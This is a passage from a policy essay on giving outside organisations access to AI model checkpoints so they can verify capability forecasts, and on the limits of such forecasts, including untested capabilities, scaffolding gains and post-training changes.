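The most serious objection to access is that a large collection of a model's written reasoning could help a competitor copy the model. Developers can reduce that risk by running the tests on their own computers and limiting how much data leaves. These measures don't protect a secret that fits in one sentence, such as a detail of the training method, so for those the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

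Cost is easier to deal with. The cheapest arrangement is for the outside organisation to supply a fixed set of tests, which the developer runs on its checkpoints, but then the outsiders can't follow up a surprising result. Giving them direct access to the checkpoints would solve this, but would require more staff and more trust.

Test results from unfinished models are also hard to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a benchmark may reveal little about an early model before finetuning. A pretrained checkpoint can fail because it doesn't follow instructions, even if it has the relevant knowledge. Testing a checkpoint can also overestimate the final model's risk, because harmful behaviour may actually be gone by the end of training. A bad result partway through is best treated as a reason to test the final model more thoroughly.

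Current commitments to outside review don't go this far. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits important information. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to give them any checkpoints. OpenAI said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, but didn't say whether they would see earlier versions.

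Outside organisations could also track how accurate the forecasts are. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers write down their methods and scoring criteria before an assessment so that they can't adjust them afterwards. Similarly, before a training run starts, a developer could tell an outside organisation which capability it is forecasting, the pass mark and a 90% interval for the onset. The organisation would then need only the checkpoint scores to check the forecast. Doing this for several models would produce a record of forecast accuracy for the largest runs, which doesn't exist in public today.

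### What the forecasts leave out

All of these methods start from a specified test, so they can't warn of a capability that nobody thought to test. Developers also disagree about which capabilities to cover. METR's comparison shows that Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and handles it through other policies. The EU code's unreached tier is a higher level of a risk that the developer has already identified, so it doesn't cover unforeseen capabilities either.

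A model can also gain abilities after its tests. A better scaffold nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified without any change to its weights. People can combine two models, using one for ideas and another for practical details, and get past an obstacle that would stop either model alone. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

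A forecast for the end of pretraining also doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that follows, or a customer's finetuning a year after release. Anthropic's 2024 rule partly addressed this by treating six months of post-training improvements as a reason to test again, even if compute hadn't grown. If a model's weights are public, the developer can keep testing it as new tools and training methods appear, but can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.
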